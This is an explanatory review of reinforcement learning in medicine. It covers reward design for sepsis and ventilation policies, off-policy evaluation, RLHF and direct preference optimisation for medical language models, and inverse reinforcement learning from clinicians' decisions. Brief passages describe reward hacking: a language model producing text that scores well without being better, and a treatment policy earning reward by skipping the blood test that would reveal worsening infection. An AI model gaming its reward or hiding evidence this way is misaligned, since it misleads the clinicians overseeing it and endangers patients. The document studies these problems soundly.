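# Reinforcement learning from expert feedback in medicine: defining the reward, handling clinician disagreement and keeping audit trails

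## How a clinician's judgement becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose the actions that earn the highest total of a numerical reward. The rules of a board game determine the reward, but in medicine someone has to define it. Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* that a treatment plan has to account for tolerability, cost, quality of life and how easily a patient can keep to it, as well as survival. Usually a clinician weighs these against each other. Expert feedback here means any judgement by a clinician that engineers use to train a system, such as a number chosen for the reward, a decision to give a drug, or a preference for one written answer over another.

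### One decision in intensive care

A patient is in septic shock, meaning that an infection has pushed their blood pressure dangerously low. They are already receiving norepinephrine, a drug that tightens the blood vessels, and the doctor must decide whether to add a second drug, vasopressin, this hour or wait. International guidelines suggest considering vasopressin when blood pressure stays low, but randomised trials provide little evidence on when to start it. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), known as the OVISS study, treats this decision as a reinforcement learning problem, and its parts illustrate the field's vocabulary.

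The **state** is what the system knows about the patient at a given time. In OVISS, it includes 14 measurements covering vital signs, laboratory values and organ support such as mechanical ventilation, updated hourly for up to 120 hours. The **action** is the choice available, here whether to start vasopressin. A **policy** is the rule that picks an action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) compares it to a clinical protocol, though a policy can use far more detail about the individual patient. The **reward** is a number assigned to each hour, which in OVISS combines death in hospital with four bodily measures, using weights fixed in advance.

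All this relies on the Markov assumption that the current state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next. This assumption rarely holds exactly. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, object that the OVISS state leaves out recent trends and whether the patient got the right antibiotics in time, so two patients who need different treatment can have the same state.

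A good decision now may pay off only days later, so the system does not chase the reward of the next hour alone. It maximises the expected **discounted return**, the sum of all future rewards with later ones shrunk:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward in the current hour, r₁ is the reward in the next, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Kalimouttou and colleagues set γ at 0.99. With hourly steps, a reward one day away then keeps 79% of its weight and a reward five days away keeps 30%. At 0.95 those figures fall to 29% and 0.2%. Murray and colleagues describe the full range tried in OVISS, 0.90 to 0.99, as heavily weighted towards the long term. With hourly steps, that seems wrong for the lower values. At 0.99, patients whose care matched the learned rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81). At 0.95 the association weakened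 to an odds ratio of 0.91, and the confidence interval included no effect.

### Learning from records, and judging a policy nobody has used

A program can learn a board game by trial and error, but a program that learns to treat shock cannot try out bad ideas on patients. For this reason, Zhao (2026) explains in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, most reinforcement learning in healthcare is **offline**, meaning that it works from records of what clinicians have already done. OVISS, for example, learned its rule from the records of 3,608 patients in California and never treated anyone.

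An offline learning system can overestimate the return from an action that clinicians almost never took, because the records contain almost no data to correct the estimate. Since the system is trained to maximise return, it will tend to favour actions whose returns it has overestimated. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) describes one family of remedies, which restricts the learned policy to actions that appear in the data.

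The same records then have to serve for judging the result. **Off-policy evaluation** estimates the average return that patients would have had under the new policy, using histories that clinicians produced under their own. A common method, and the one OVISS used, is weighted importance sampling. Each patient's history gets a weight: for every decision in it, divide the probability that the new policy would have done what the clinician did by the probability that clinicians did it, and multiply these ratios together. The estimate is the weighted average of the returns,

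V = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where Gᵢ is the return of patient i and wᵢ the weight. Histories that look like the new policy count for a lot, and those that look unlike it count for little. If the new policy would never have done what the clinician did at some hour, the whole history drops to zero.

Long treatment histories give clinicians and the policy many chances to disagree, so the usable data shrink fast. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, report that for one sepsis policy a cohort of 3,855 patients had an effective size of a few dozen. They conclude that the method is most reliable for refining existing practice and least reliable for discovering something new. This is a concern for OVISS, whose rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients in the external validation data, where clinicians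 gave it to 31%. Even among the 2,362 patients for whom both the rule and the clinicians chose the drug, they chose the same hour in only 14% of cases.

Confounding is the other weakness, and more data does not remove it. Gottesman and colleagues give the example of very sick patients, who receive fluids earlier and die more often. An analysis that doesn't account for how sick they were will make the fluids look harmful. In OVISS, an unrecorded factor could explain the whole mortality finding if it raised both a patient's chance of getting rule-like care and the risk of death by about 46%. Kalimouttou and colleagues did not test the rule prospectively, and they call for randomised trials before anyone uses it at the bedside.

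The reward also limits what an evaluation can show. OVISS reports that its rule beat clinicians by 31 points of reward (95% confidence interval 15 to 52) on weighted importance sampling. If the reward's weights misstate what matters to patients, even a perfect evaluation will measure the wrong thing.

### The second family: medical language models

Two kinds of system learn from clinicians' judgements: treatment policies like these, and language models that answer medical questions or draft documents. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast body of text, then tune it. In reinforcement learning terms, the question is the state, the answer is the action, and the model is the policy, which assigns a probability to every possible answer. Most methods treat each question as a separate problem with a single step, so they need no discounting.

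A language model can write thousands of trial answers during training without touching a patient, so developers need not confine it to past records. But these answers produce no patient outcomes, so for open-ended questions the reward depends even more heavily on someone's opinion of the text. That opinion need not come from a clinician. *Decoding large language models for radiology* (Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates human-feedback training with a chest X-ray report system that learned from the preferences of another language model acting as judge.

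### Five routes from judgement to reward

Clinicians' judgements reach the reward by five main routes, and each one works only if something else is true.

| Route | What the clinician supplies | What the designer has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen weights | Numbers that trade one outcome against another | The numbers match the trade-offs clinicians would accept, and the list of outcomes leaves out nothing important |
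| Past decisions and notes | Records of treatment, and written accounts of how patients fared | The decisions were close to the best available, and the notes track how well treatment went |
| Overrides | A rejected or altered recommendation, and what the clinician did instead | The clinician disagreed on medical grounds and had the skill to judge |
| Comparisons | A choice between two answers | One scale of quality lies behind everyone's choices |
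| Rubrics | A list of criteria, often with points, for grading an answer | The criteria cover what makes an answer good, and whoever grades applies them as the clinician meant |

People who choose the weights in a reward are making a clinical judgement about how bad each outcome is, whether or not they are clinicians. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, which concerns blood pressure during surgery, uses a reward of +15 if the patient avoids kidney injury in the three days after the operation, −15 if not, and −1.75 for each time step with low blood pressure. Ignoring discounting, the 30-point difference makes one kidney injury as bad as about 17 steps of low pressure.

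Learning from clinicians' past decisions avoids the need to state any such exchange rate. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that would explain what clinicians did. In an example from *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (2024), it might reveal that doctors who treat low blood pressure in intensive care also care about keeping fluid out of the lungs. But the method assumes that observed behaviour is near-optimal, so it infers false priorities from mistakes in the record. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) also notes that the same policy may be optimal for many reward functions. For example, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. Clinical notes are another source of evidence. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) proposes to learn a reward from discharge summaries,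 which it treats as a source of preferences between whole courses of illness.

When a clinician overrides a system's recommendation, the result resembles a comparison between two options, but nobody has to request it. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) interpret the override as a statement that the clinician's choice was better for this patient. But clinicians may have other reasons for an override. In one of the paper's examples, a nurse practitioner rejects a heart-failure drug because he has never started a patient on it, although he agrees that the guidelines favour it. If the training signal ignores his reason, it treats his caution as evidence against the drug.

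Clinicians have to spend extra time producing weights, comparisons and rubrics for training, whereas they already produce decisions, notes and overrides in their ordinary work. The drawback of using the latter is that clinicians made them for some other purpose.

### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

Comparisons have the most developed mathematics of the five, and Singh and colleagues adapt the same mathematics to overrides. The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in three steps:

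1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. This gives a starting model.
2. The starting model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices the developers fit a **reward model**, which gives any answer a score.
3. The developers train the starting model further by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as the reward.

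People are asked to compare answers because judging two is often much easier than writing an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

The second step needs a bridge from choices to scores, and the usual one is the **Bradley–Terry model**. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

When answers A and B have equal rewards, the probability that a clinician prefers A is one half, and it rises towards 1 as A's reward increases relative to B's. Suppose four clinicians compare two answers to a question about chest pain and three prefer A. The reward gap that best fits the data makes the probability ¾. That requires exp(−(r_A − r_B)) = ⅓, so r_A − r_B = ln 3, or about 1.10.

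Only the gap between the two rewards has meaning, so rewards of 1.10 and 0 fit exactly as well as 101.10 and 100. Three out of four gives the same gap as 300 out of 400, but the usual approximate 95% interval runs from about −1.2 to 3.4 in the small sample and from 0.87 to 1.32 in the large one. If all four clinicians had chosen A, the best-fitting gap would be infinite. In practice, developers take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score, and train it on all the comparisons together instead of fitting each pair separately. A verdict on one pair therefore also changes the scores of similar answers.

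The formula also assumes that all raters share the same underlying reward, which Liu, Shi and Sun single out as often false. Four clinicians who are each unsure and would pick A three times in four produce a gap of 1.10, as do three who are certain of A and one who is certain of B. The fit cannot distinguish these cases, and in both it treats the lone vote for B as noise.

In the third step, training for the highest score alone tends to go wrong. The reward model has seen only answers of the kind that people compared, and its scores for very different text are guesswork. A model that trains hard against it may find text that scores well and is no better, which is known as reward hacking. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

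maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a question, y an answer, π the model in training and π_ref the starting model. E is the average over questions and the model's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. The number β sets how heavily that difference is penalised.

This objective has an exact solution. The ideal tuned model gives each answer a probability proportional to

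π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

If the starting model in the chest-pain example was equally likely to write A or B, then with β = 1 the tuned model favours A by exp(1.10), or 3 to 1, which matches the clinicians' own split. With β = 0.5 the odds become 9 to 1, and with β = 0.1 they reach about 59,000 to 1. The clinicians' votes determine the 1.10, but whoever sets β decides whether the quarter of votes for B has any noticeable effect on the model's answers. The starting model also affects the result. If it had written B nine times as often as A, then at β = 1 the tuned model would still write B three times as often as A, against the majority's advice.

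Rafailov and colleagues used the same solution to shorten the procedure. They rearranged it to express the reward gap between two answers in terms of the probabilities that the tuned and starting models give those answers, and substituted that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. Their method, direct preference optimisation, trains the model on the comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. It still assumes a single scale of quality. Vahdati and colleagues cite a use in radiology, where developers applied the method to stop a report-writing model from inventing comparisons with earlier scans.

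## Writing the reward function by hand

Designers who write a reward by hand must choose which outcome to reward, when to give the reward, which bodily signals to reward along the way, and how to weight each part. Sepsis illustrates all of these choices well because several research groups have written rewards for the same two treatments, intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs such as norepinephrine and vasopressin).

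### The endpoint and its timing

The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018). The researchers divided patients' records into four-hour steps, then sorted the patients' conditions into 750 states and their treatment into 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose. The reward came only at the end of each record and was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died. The learned policy scored higher than clinicians on off-policy evaluation. In a second set of hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match the policy's recommendations.

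Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, defend the 90-day endpoint by arguing that long-term survival is what matters to patients. They cite trials in which treatment aimed at improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels worsened survival. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, argue that a system should be judged only on what it controls. If it is penalised for a death 60 days after discharge, it may learn that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake. They count deaths in intensive care instead, which means that a patient who leaves the unit and dies a week later counts as a success.

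Neither version accounts for lasting effects on survivors. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* points out that a reward with only two values cannot account for length of stay or cost. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) wanted to improve patients' quality of life, but their database held too little information about life after discharge. They used length of stay in intensive care as a stand-in, alongside mortality and where the patient went afterwards.

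Giving the reward only at the end also makes learning hard. The AI Clinician's records run to 20 steps, so the algorithm has to estimate which of up to 20 decisions led to the +100. Resilient patients can survive poor treatment, and very sick patients can die despite good treatment. This random variation averages out with enough patients, but many combinations of state and dose occur only a handful of times.

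Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) argue in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that, without a short-term reward, the system could not learn the link between blood pressure and the drugs that raise it. In their re-creation, the learned policy left one patient untreated through hours of dangerously low pressure. This is weak evidence about the original system because, as Komorowski and colleagues pointed out in reply, the re-creation used different patients and one-hour steps, and the paper shows a single case.

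Another of their objections, which is harder to dismiss, is that a policy of giving no drugs to anyone usually scored higher than the clinicians did in the 2018 results. Komorowski and colleagues answer that the estimate for such a policy draws only on patients who received no drugs, who were the healthiest, and that the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. That explains the result, but it also means that the method scores different policies on different kinds of patient, which weakens the comparison between the AI Clinician and doctors too. By 2019 its designers were calling the system a proof of concept, far from ready for use as a medical device. It is now best read as part of the field's history rather than as evidence about how to treat sepsis.

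### Signals along the way

The usual remedy for a late reward is to add smaller ones earlier. *TECM* (2025) notes that most sepsis research bases these earlier rewards on discrete states such as the SOFA score, which rates how badly a patient's organs are failing. High scores are penalised because they mean a sicker patient.

In 2017 Raghu and colleagues penalised both high SOFA scores and increases in them, and the learned policy recommended gentler treatment for the most severe cases. They attributed this to a shortage of severe cases in the data. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* reports a better explanation from *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018). Doctors treat severe sepsis aggressively, so in the records aggressive treatment always came with high SOFA scores and therefore with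 penalties. The records contained no severely ill patients whom doctors had left untreated, so the system had no data on the worse outcomes that would have followed.

Xu and colleagues warn that giving a point for every step with mean blood pressure between 70 and 80 encourages any treatment that directly pushes the pressure into that range, whether or not the patient recovers. If the system also decides which tests to order, it can raise its reward by not ordering the blood test that would reveal a worsening infection.

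There is a way to add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. Choose a function Φ (phi) that scores how well a patient is in each state. For every step from a state s to the next state s′, add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the original reward. This is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It works because the additions cancel. Over a stay of T steps their discounted sum is

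(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If death and discharge both have a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. This term depends on how ill the patient was on arrival, before the policy had taken any action.

Suppose Φ is minus the SOFA score and γ is 1. One patient arrives with a score of 10, improves to 6, relapses to 8, improves to 4 and goes home. The additions to the reward are 4, −2, 4 and, on discharge, another 4. A second patient arrives with a score of 10, worsens to 15 and dies. The additions are −5 for the decline and 15 at death. Both sets of additions total 10, so only the original +100 or −100 distinguishes the two patients' total rewards. The system learns faster with the additions because an improvement now registers in the step where it happens, so less data is needed to connect it with a treatment.

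The guarantee holds only if Φ depends on the state alone (later work extends it to time and actions) and γ is the same as in the return. It also concerns the best policy in principle, and a system trained on a few thousand records may still learn a different one. Raghu's reward did not have the required form. Even a reward based on the plain change in SOFA score, without the γ, adds an extra penalty at every step, equal to 1% of the new score when γ = 0.99.

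Shaping of this kind cannot express a clinical priority, because the best policy stays the same even if the designer doubles every weight in Φ. A designer who thinks a day on a ventilator is bad in itself has to add a weighted term for it to the reward itself, outside Φ.

### What a weight means

Take a reward with two terms:

reward = 100 × probability of survival − w × days of organ support

The reward is the survival percentage minus w points for each day of organ support, such as a ventilator or dialysis. Treatment A gives 80% survival with an average of 12 days of support, and treatment B gives 77% with 4 days. A scores 80 − 12w and B scores 77 − 4w, so they tie when 8w = 3, at w = 0.375. A scores higher if w is below that value, and B scores higher if w is above it.

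| w | Treatment A | Treatment B | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 77.0 | A |
| 0.3 | 76.4 | 75.8 | A |
| 0.375 | 75.5 | 75.5 | Tie |
| 0.4 | 75.2 | 75.4 | B |
| 1 | 68.0 | 73.0 | B |

One point of reward equals one percentage point of survival, so a weight of 0.375 makes a day of organ support as bad as losing 0.375 points of survival. Among 100 patients, A saves three more lives than B but requires 800 more days of support. A and B tie at this weight, which means the designer is treating one death as equivalent to about 267 days of support. At a weight of 0.3, one death is equivalent to 333 days, and at 0.4, to 250. Few people reading the code would question the difference between 0.3 and 0.4, but it changes the recommendation from A to B for every patient like this.

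The tipping point also depends on the reward scale and on survival estimates that may be wrong. If A's true survival is 79%, the tipping point moves to 0.25. On the AI Clinician's scale, where survival and death are 200 points apart, the same trade needs a weight of 0.75. A weight copied from one study into another can therefore represent a different trade-off. The formula also has a flaw in how it handles early deaths. A patient who dies on the second day needs very little organ support, and unless the designer handles deaths separately, the formula counts this as a small benefit.

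Simulations of cancer treatment ran into this problem early. In 2009 Yufan Zhao and colleagues built a simulated trial with a reward based on tumour size, toxicity and survival, in which a patient's death scored −60. Later simulations kept the same general design. *Reinforcement Learning for Precision Oncology* (Eckardt, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) describes several that reward tumour response and penalise side effects.

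Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, cite the −60 as a striking example of an arbitrary reward and propose doing without the number. Instead, a person compares two whole courses of treatment and judges that one is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. A policy makes some courses more likely than others, and one policy is preferable to another if, for every possible course, it is at least as likely to produce that course or a better one. To learn such a policy, the system simulates each available action from a given state, compares the results and trains a model to rank the actions.

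It is easier to make comparisons like these than to defend −60 against −50 or −80. But if the only agreed rules are that survival is better than death and that fewer days on machines are better than more, the method cannot rank A against B. Somebody still has to choose between them, and that choice implies a w above or below 0.375. The method also relies on simulation, because a hospital record contains only one course per patient. Later work on sepsis looks for the comparisons in clinical notes instead.

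Roggeveen and colleagues keep the weights and test how much the results depend on them. Using 1,118 admissions of Dutch COVID-19 patients on ventilators, they trained policies that set the oxygen concentration and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. The interim reward tracks gas exchange in the lungs, and the terminal reward covers death, length of stay and discharge destination. They trained 69,120 models under six relative weightings of the two rewards, from 0.25 to 8, and derived two policies from each model. Of these, 17,182 performed well under the reward used to train them. When they were evaluated under the other five weightings, 44% no longer performed well, although the patients and the recommendations were the same.

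*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* also advises checking how sensitive a policy is to the reward. A policy that passes still looks good across a 32-fold range of weights, but it may not be the best at any of them. One model that passed was biased against combining high oxygen with fairly high pressure, and Roggeveen and colleagues thought this bias alone could rule it out for clinical use.

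### Penalties and prohibitions

Clinicians would rule out some actions whatever the expected benefit, such as giving a drug to a patient with a known severe allergy to it. A designer can attach a large penalty to such an action or remove it from the list of choices. Removal is usually safer, because a system with only a penalty will still choose the action whenever the estimated benefit is larger than the penalty. In offline learning, these estimates are often wrong.

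In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), for example, rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and examined a state in which patients' measurements were mostly normal. Clinicians most often gave these patients very little fluid and no vasopressor. They did so 161 times, and 148 of those patients survived. Six patients received far more fluid together with a vasopressor, and all six survived. With a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, the raw averages are 84 for the first treatment and 100 for the second. The learned policy recommended the second, more aggressive treatment.

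By those averages, the aggressive treatment would have stayed ahead with a penalty of 10 but not with a penalty of 20. But the 16-point gap is based on six people, and an exact 95% confidence interval for six survivals out of six extends down to 54%. A designer cannot choose a penalty to outweigh an error of unknown size. A penalty of 10,000 causes a different problem, because a few rare events then swamp everything else the system could learn from the data.

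Penalties can also push a policy too far the other way. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Winkler, Zsidai and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of a system that recommends antibiotics after knee replacement and is rewarded when they cover the infection. Its safest way to avoid penalties is to recommend broad-spectrum antibiotics for everyone, including patients who need none.

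Prohibitions also have drawbacks. Komorowski and colleagues barred any action that clinicians had taken fewer than five times in a given state, so the treatment with six patients was still allowed. A higher threshold would have excluded it but would also have tied the system more closely to existing practice. Roggeveen and colleagues let their restricted policy move only one step up or down from the current ventilator settings. This prevents alarming jumps but also rules out a large increase when a deteriorating patient needs one, so in some cases the doctor's decision scored higher than anything the policy could recommend. A prohibition suits an action that clinicians would refuse whatever the expected benefit. If they would sometimes accept the action, they are trading its harms against its benefits, and the designer has to find a weight for it in the reward function.

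### Letting a language model draft the reward

Xu and colleagues use a large language model for much of this work. Their procedure, medR, first summarizes each measurement in the records by its average, its spread, how often it is missing, and how it correlates with death and with treatment. The language model then picks the measurements that matter for the disease and gives a reason for each. It does this several times, and a vote decides which ones to keep. Xu and colleagues compare the vote to consulting several clinicians, which seems generous because repeated answers from one model share its systematic errors. Clinicians then check the selection and the reasons.

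Next, the language model writes the reward as computer code, following a fixed form:

R = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t) − λC(a)

Φ(s, t) = δ(t) × sum over measurements of (ω × S × U)

- S is the survival term. It rises as a measurement approaches its healthy range, and ω is the weight of that measurement.
- U is the confidence term. It shrinks as the measurement gets older, because a normal heart rate from 12 hours ago is poor evidence about the patient now.
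- C is the competence term, a cost that grows with the intensity of treatment. If two treatments have the same effect, the gentler one scores higher. The number λ sets how much this cost counts.
- δ(t) falls with time, to discourage long stays.

The first part looks like potential-based shaping, but it is not added to an original reward. The formula leaves out death because Xu and colleagues consider survival too noisy a signal to learn from and keep it for checking the candidates. Φ therefore determines which policy is best, whereas potential-based shaping would leave the best policy unchanged.

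The cancellation still applies, so apart from the penalty for treatment, a patient's total reward depends only on their condition at the start and end of the record and on when the record ends. Xu and colleagues write that δ(t) forces the system to stabilise patients early, but given this total, that is true only if early improvement also ends the stay sooner. The treatment penalty likewise discourages treatment but sets no upper limit on the dose unless someone adjusts λ until a stated limit holds.

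The language model produces several candidate rewards, and medR scores each on data from past patients in three ways. It checks whether the total reward correlates with an outcome score built from survival and stable SOFA scores, whether the reward avoids giving credit when the measurements were old, and whether it tracks improvement relative to the dose. A genetic algorithm finds the candidates that no other candidate matches or beats on all three measures, and medR selects the one closest to a perfect score on all of them. Selecting by distance weights the three aims against each other, and no clinician has chosen that trade-off.

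Xu and colleagues trained policies for sepsis (7,501 patients), ventilator settings (2,168) and dialysis dose (857). The table gives each policy's estimated return with a 95% interval. Higher returns, meaning those closer to zero, are better.

| Task | Clinicians | Best hand-written reward | medR with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | −54.50 | −13.12 (−14.03 to −12.24) | −12.37 (−13.12 to −11.63) |
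| Ventilation | −56.94 | −24.30 (−25.59 to −23.20) | −18.96 (−20.77 to −17.13) |
| Dialysis | −87.61 | −34.95 (−51.31 to −17.35) | −34.73 (−52.70 to −16.53) |

For ventilation, medR clearly beats the best hand-written reward, but in sepsis the intervals overlap, and in dialysis the results are almost identical. A reward of ±100 for survival alone, like the AI Clinician's, came last among the rewards tested in sepsis, at −45.34. Xu and colleagues also report gains over clinicians of 77.3%, 66.7% and 60.3%, but these are percentages of a score with an arbitrary zero point. A bigger concern is that they compared all the policies on one scale using a reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, so the table's rankings depend on how that reward defines good care.

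They had no accepted measure to use instead. *Reward the Reward Designer* (Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, 2025) argues that reward design is the bottleneck for reinforcement learning on clinical data, and that researchers should benchmark rewards, publish them and get credit for them as contributions in their own right. The medR results support the case for benchmarks, and suggest that a benchmark would need a measure of success that does not come from any of the competing rewards, and patients from more than one hospital. When Xu and colleagues tried a published ventilation reward on their own patients, it gave too little feedback to train a policy.

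### Clinicians reading simulated cases

Clinicians who cannot judge a formula can often judge a patient's chart, and Ji and colleagues used this to examine the AI Clinician. The system includes a model of how patients move from state to state, so it can simulate a patient's course under its own recommendations. The researchers picked cases where the policy recommended far more aggressive treatment than doctors had given, or where the predicted outcome was far better than the real one. They then set five simulated courses beside the patient's actual measurements and notes.

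One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery, and doctors had already cut back her fluids and vasopressors. The policy restarted both at higher doses. In two of the five simulations, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving a vasopressor. No clinician would expect this, because doctors wean patients off these drugs and watch them before discharge. Two patients are too few to show how common a fault is, so Ji and colleagues checked the whole dataset. Among simulated courses that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8% ended with the patient still on a vasopressor, compared with 4.9% in the real training records.

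The timing of the reward was part of the cause. The records stop after 20 steps, and the AI Clinician's design attaches the +100 or −100 at that point as if the stay were over, although many of those patients were still in intensive care. The model learned from these records that a patient in any condition might be discharged at any moment. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues had found that simulated stays averaged 14.51 steps, close to the 14.42 in the data. But Ji and colleagues found that the distributions were quite different, with many more short stays in the simulations.

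The other patient had collapsed, and doctors found advanced lung cancer. In all five simulations he was given restricted fluids and vasopressors, neither of which treats a tumour, and was alive after 90 days. In reality, he, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment, and he died soon after moving to comfort care. Komorowski and colleagues had tried to exclude patients whose doctors withdrew treatment, but their filter applied to deaths within 24 hours of the end of the record, and the decision in his case came 12 days after the record ended. Ji and colleagues suggest that his doctors may have known during the intensive care stay that comfort was the goal, but the reward for his death was still −100.

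## Inferring the reward from clinicians' decisions and notes

Instead of picking reward weights by hand, a designer can try to infer them from treatment records through inverse reinforcement learning. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, made an early attempt in intensive care. They presumed that the recorded treatment was optimal and used it to infer the reward behind doctors' decisions about taking patients off ventilators and dosing sedatives.

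### From decisions to a reward, and back to many rewards

The procedure is a loop:

1. Start with a guess at the reward function.
2. Work out which policy would earn the most under it.
3. Compare that policy's choices with the clinicians' recorded choices.
4. Adjust the reward to shrink the difference, and return to step 2.

Clinicians facing similar patients do not always do the same thing, so most methods assume only that they choose better actions more often. The probability of action a in state s is then

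π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / sum over all actions a′ of exp(Q(s, a′))

where Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a now and following the same policy afterwards. With two actions this is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with Q in place of the reward. If doctors give a vasopressor to 88% of patients in some state, the best fit puts Q for the drug about 2 points above Q for waiting.

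That 2-point difference describes what doctors do but doesn't explain why. Suppose the decision covers a single hour, in which the drug brings blood pressure back to normal in 90% of these patients and waiting does so in 50%. A reward of 5 for normal pressure makes the drug worth 4.5 and waiting worth 2.5. A reward of 2 for giving the drug, with nothing for the pressure, makes them worth 2 and 0. Both rewards predict that 88% of patients get the drug. But in patients whose pressure does not respond to the drug, the pressure reward gives no reason to use it, while the drug reward still leads to treatment 88% of the time. The original records fit both rewards equally well, so they can't show whether doctors are aiming for normal pressure or giving the drug out of habit.

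Collecting more records of the same kind does not remove the ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that several rewards usually fit even infinite data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows exactly when two rewards produce the same behaviour under the exponential model above. If patients respond to treatment in a fixed way, this happens only when the rewards differ by potential-based shaping or in situations that never arise. The pressure and drug rewards are a simple case of shaping, since they differ by 2.5 whichever action the doctor takes.

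### What doctors seem to want when blood pressure is low

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, dealt with this ambiguity by looking for a reward that a doctor could read. They used the records of 16,502 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, divided into half-hour steps, with five dose levels each for fluids and vasopressors. Intensive care doctors told them that they think of a measurement as acceptable or concerning, not as a point on a continuous scale. The reward therefore sorts five measurements (blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine and lactate) into low, medium and high, with boundaries that the algorithm learns. This gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations, each with its own reward. A penalty on non-zero rewards left about 73 combinations that mattered.

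To find the reward, the algorithm trains a classifier to distinguish the clinicians' decisions from the policy's, and adjusts the reward until the classifier can no longer tell them apart. It cannot try treatments on patients, so it finds similar patients who received the same treatment and uses what happened to them next. The policy starts as a copy of the clinicians' behaviour, which keeps these comparisons close to real cases.

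The copy chose the same doses as the clinicians in 73.7% of the test data, compared with 71.1% with an unrestricted reward and 64.4% with the readable reward. Most of the mismatches were at high doses.

A practising intensive care doctor then reviewed the readable reward and accepted its main pattern, which favoured higher blood pressure and more urine. The urine boundaries matched his own cut-offs for acting. The boundary for low blood pressure, about 47, was lower than he expected, but he thought it could mark a level to avoid. A doctor might act at 55, for example, to prevent a fall to 47. He was less convinced by the middle of the reward scale, where the model sometimes penalised bad creatinine more than bad blood pressure. This looked like an artefact, because fluids and vasopressors have little effect on creatinine. In repeated runs, the most extreme rewards stayed much the same but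 the order of the middle ones changed, which supports his view.

One doctor's approval of one reward is modest evidence, and his explanation of the 47 shows how readily an expert can make sense of an unexpected number. Also showing him deliberately wrong rewards, to see whether he rejected them, would have been more informative.

Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, did find a wrong reward that fitted the decisions as well as a sensible one. Their method begins from the idea that doctors give a vasopressor because of what they expect to happen next. It first predicts each patient's measurements two hours ahead under every available treatment, reweighting the records because sicker patients get more treatment. The reward then depends on the predicted measurements and adds up one curve for each:

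r = f₁(blood pressure) + f₂(lactate) + f₃(heart rate) + …

Each curve can bend, so the reward can be highest in a middle range. A doctor can also inspect each curve separately. This design can handle 29 changing measurements because each extra one adds a single curve, whereas in Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's design it triples the number of combinations. But separate curves cannot represent a judgement such as low blood pressure being worse when lactate is high.

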